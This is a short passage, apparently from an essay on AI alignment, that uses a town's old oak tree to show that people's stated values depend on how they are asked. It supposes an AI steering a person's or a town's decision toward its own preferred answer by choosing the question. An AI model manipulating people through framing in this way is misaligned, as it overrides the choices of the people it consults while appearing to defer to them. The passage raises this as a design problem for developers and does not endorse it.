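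The AI could still influence her decision through the way it asked. In the town with the old oak, the value residents put on the tree depends on which question they are asked. If none of their answers is the true one, an AI that had to consult them could get the answer it preferred by choosing the question. Its developers would have to decide how it should ask, or let the town decide.
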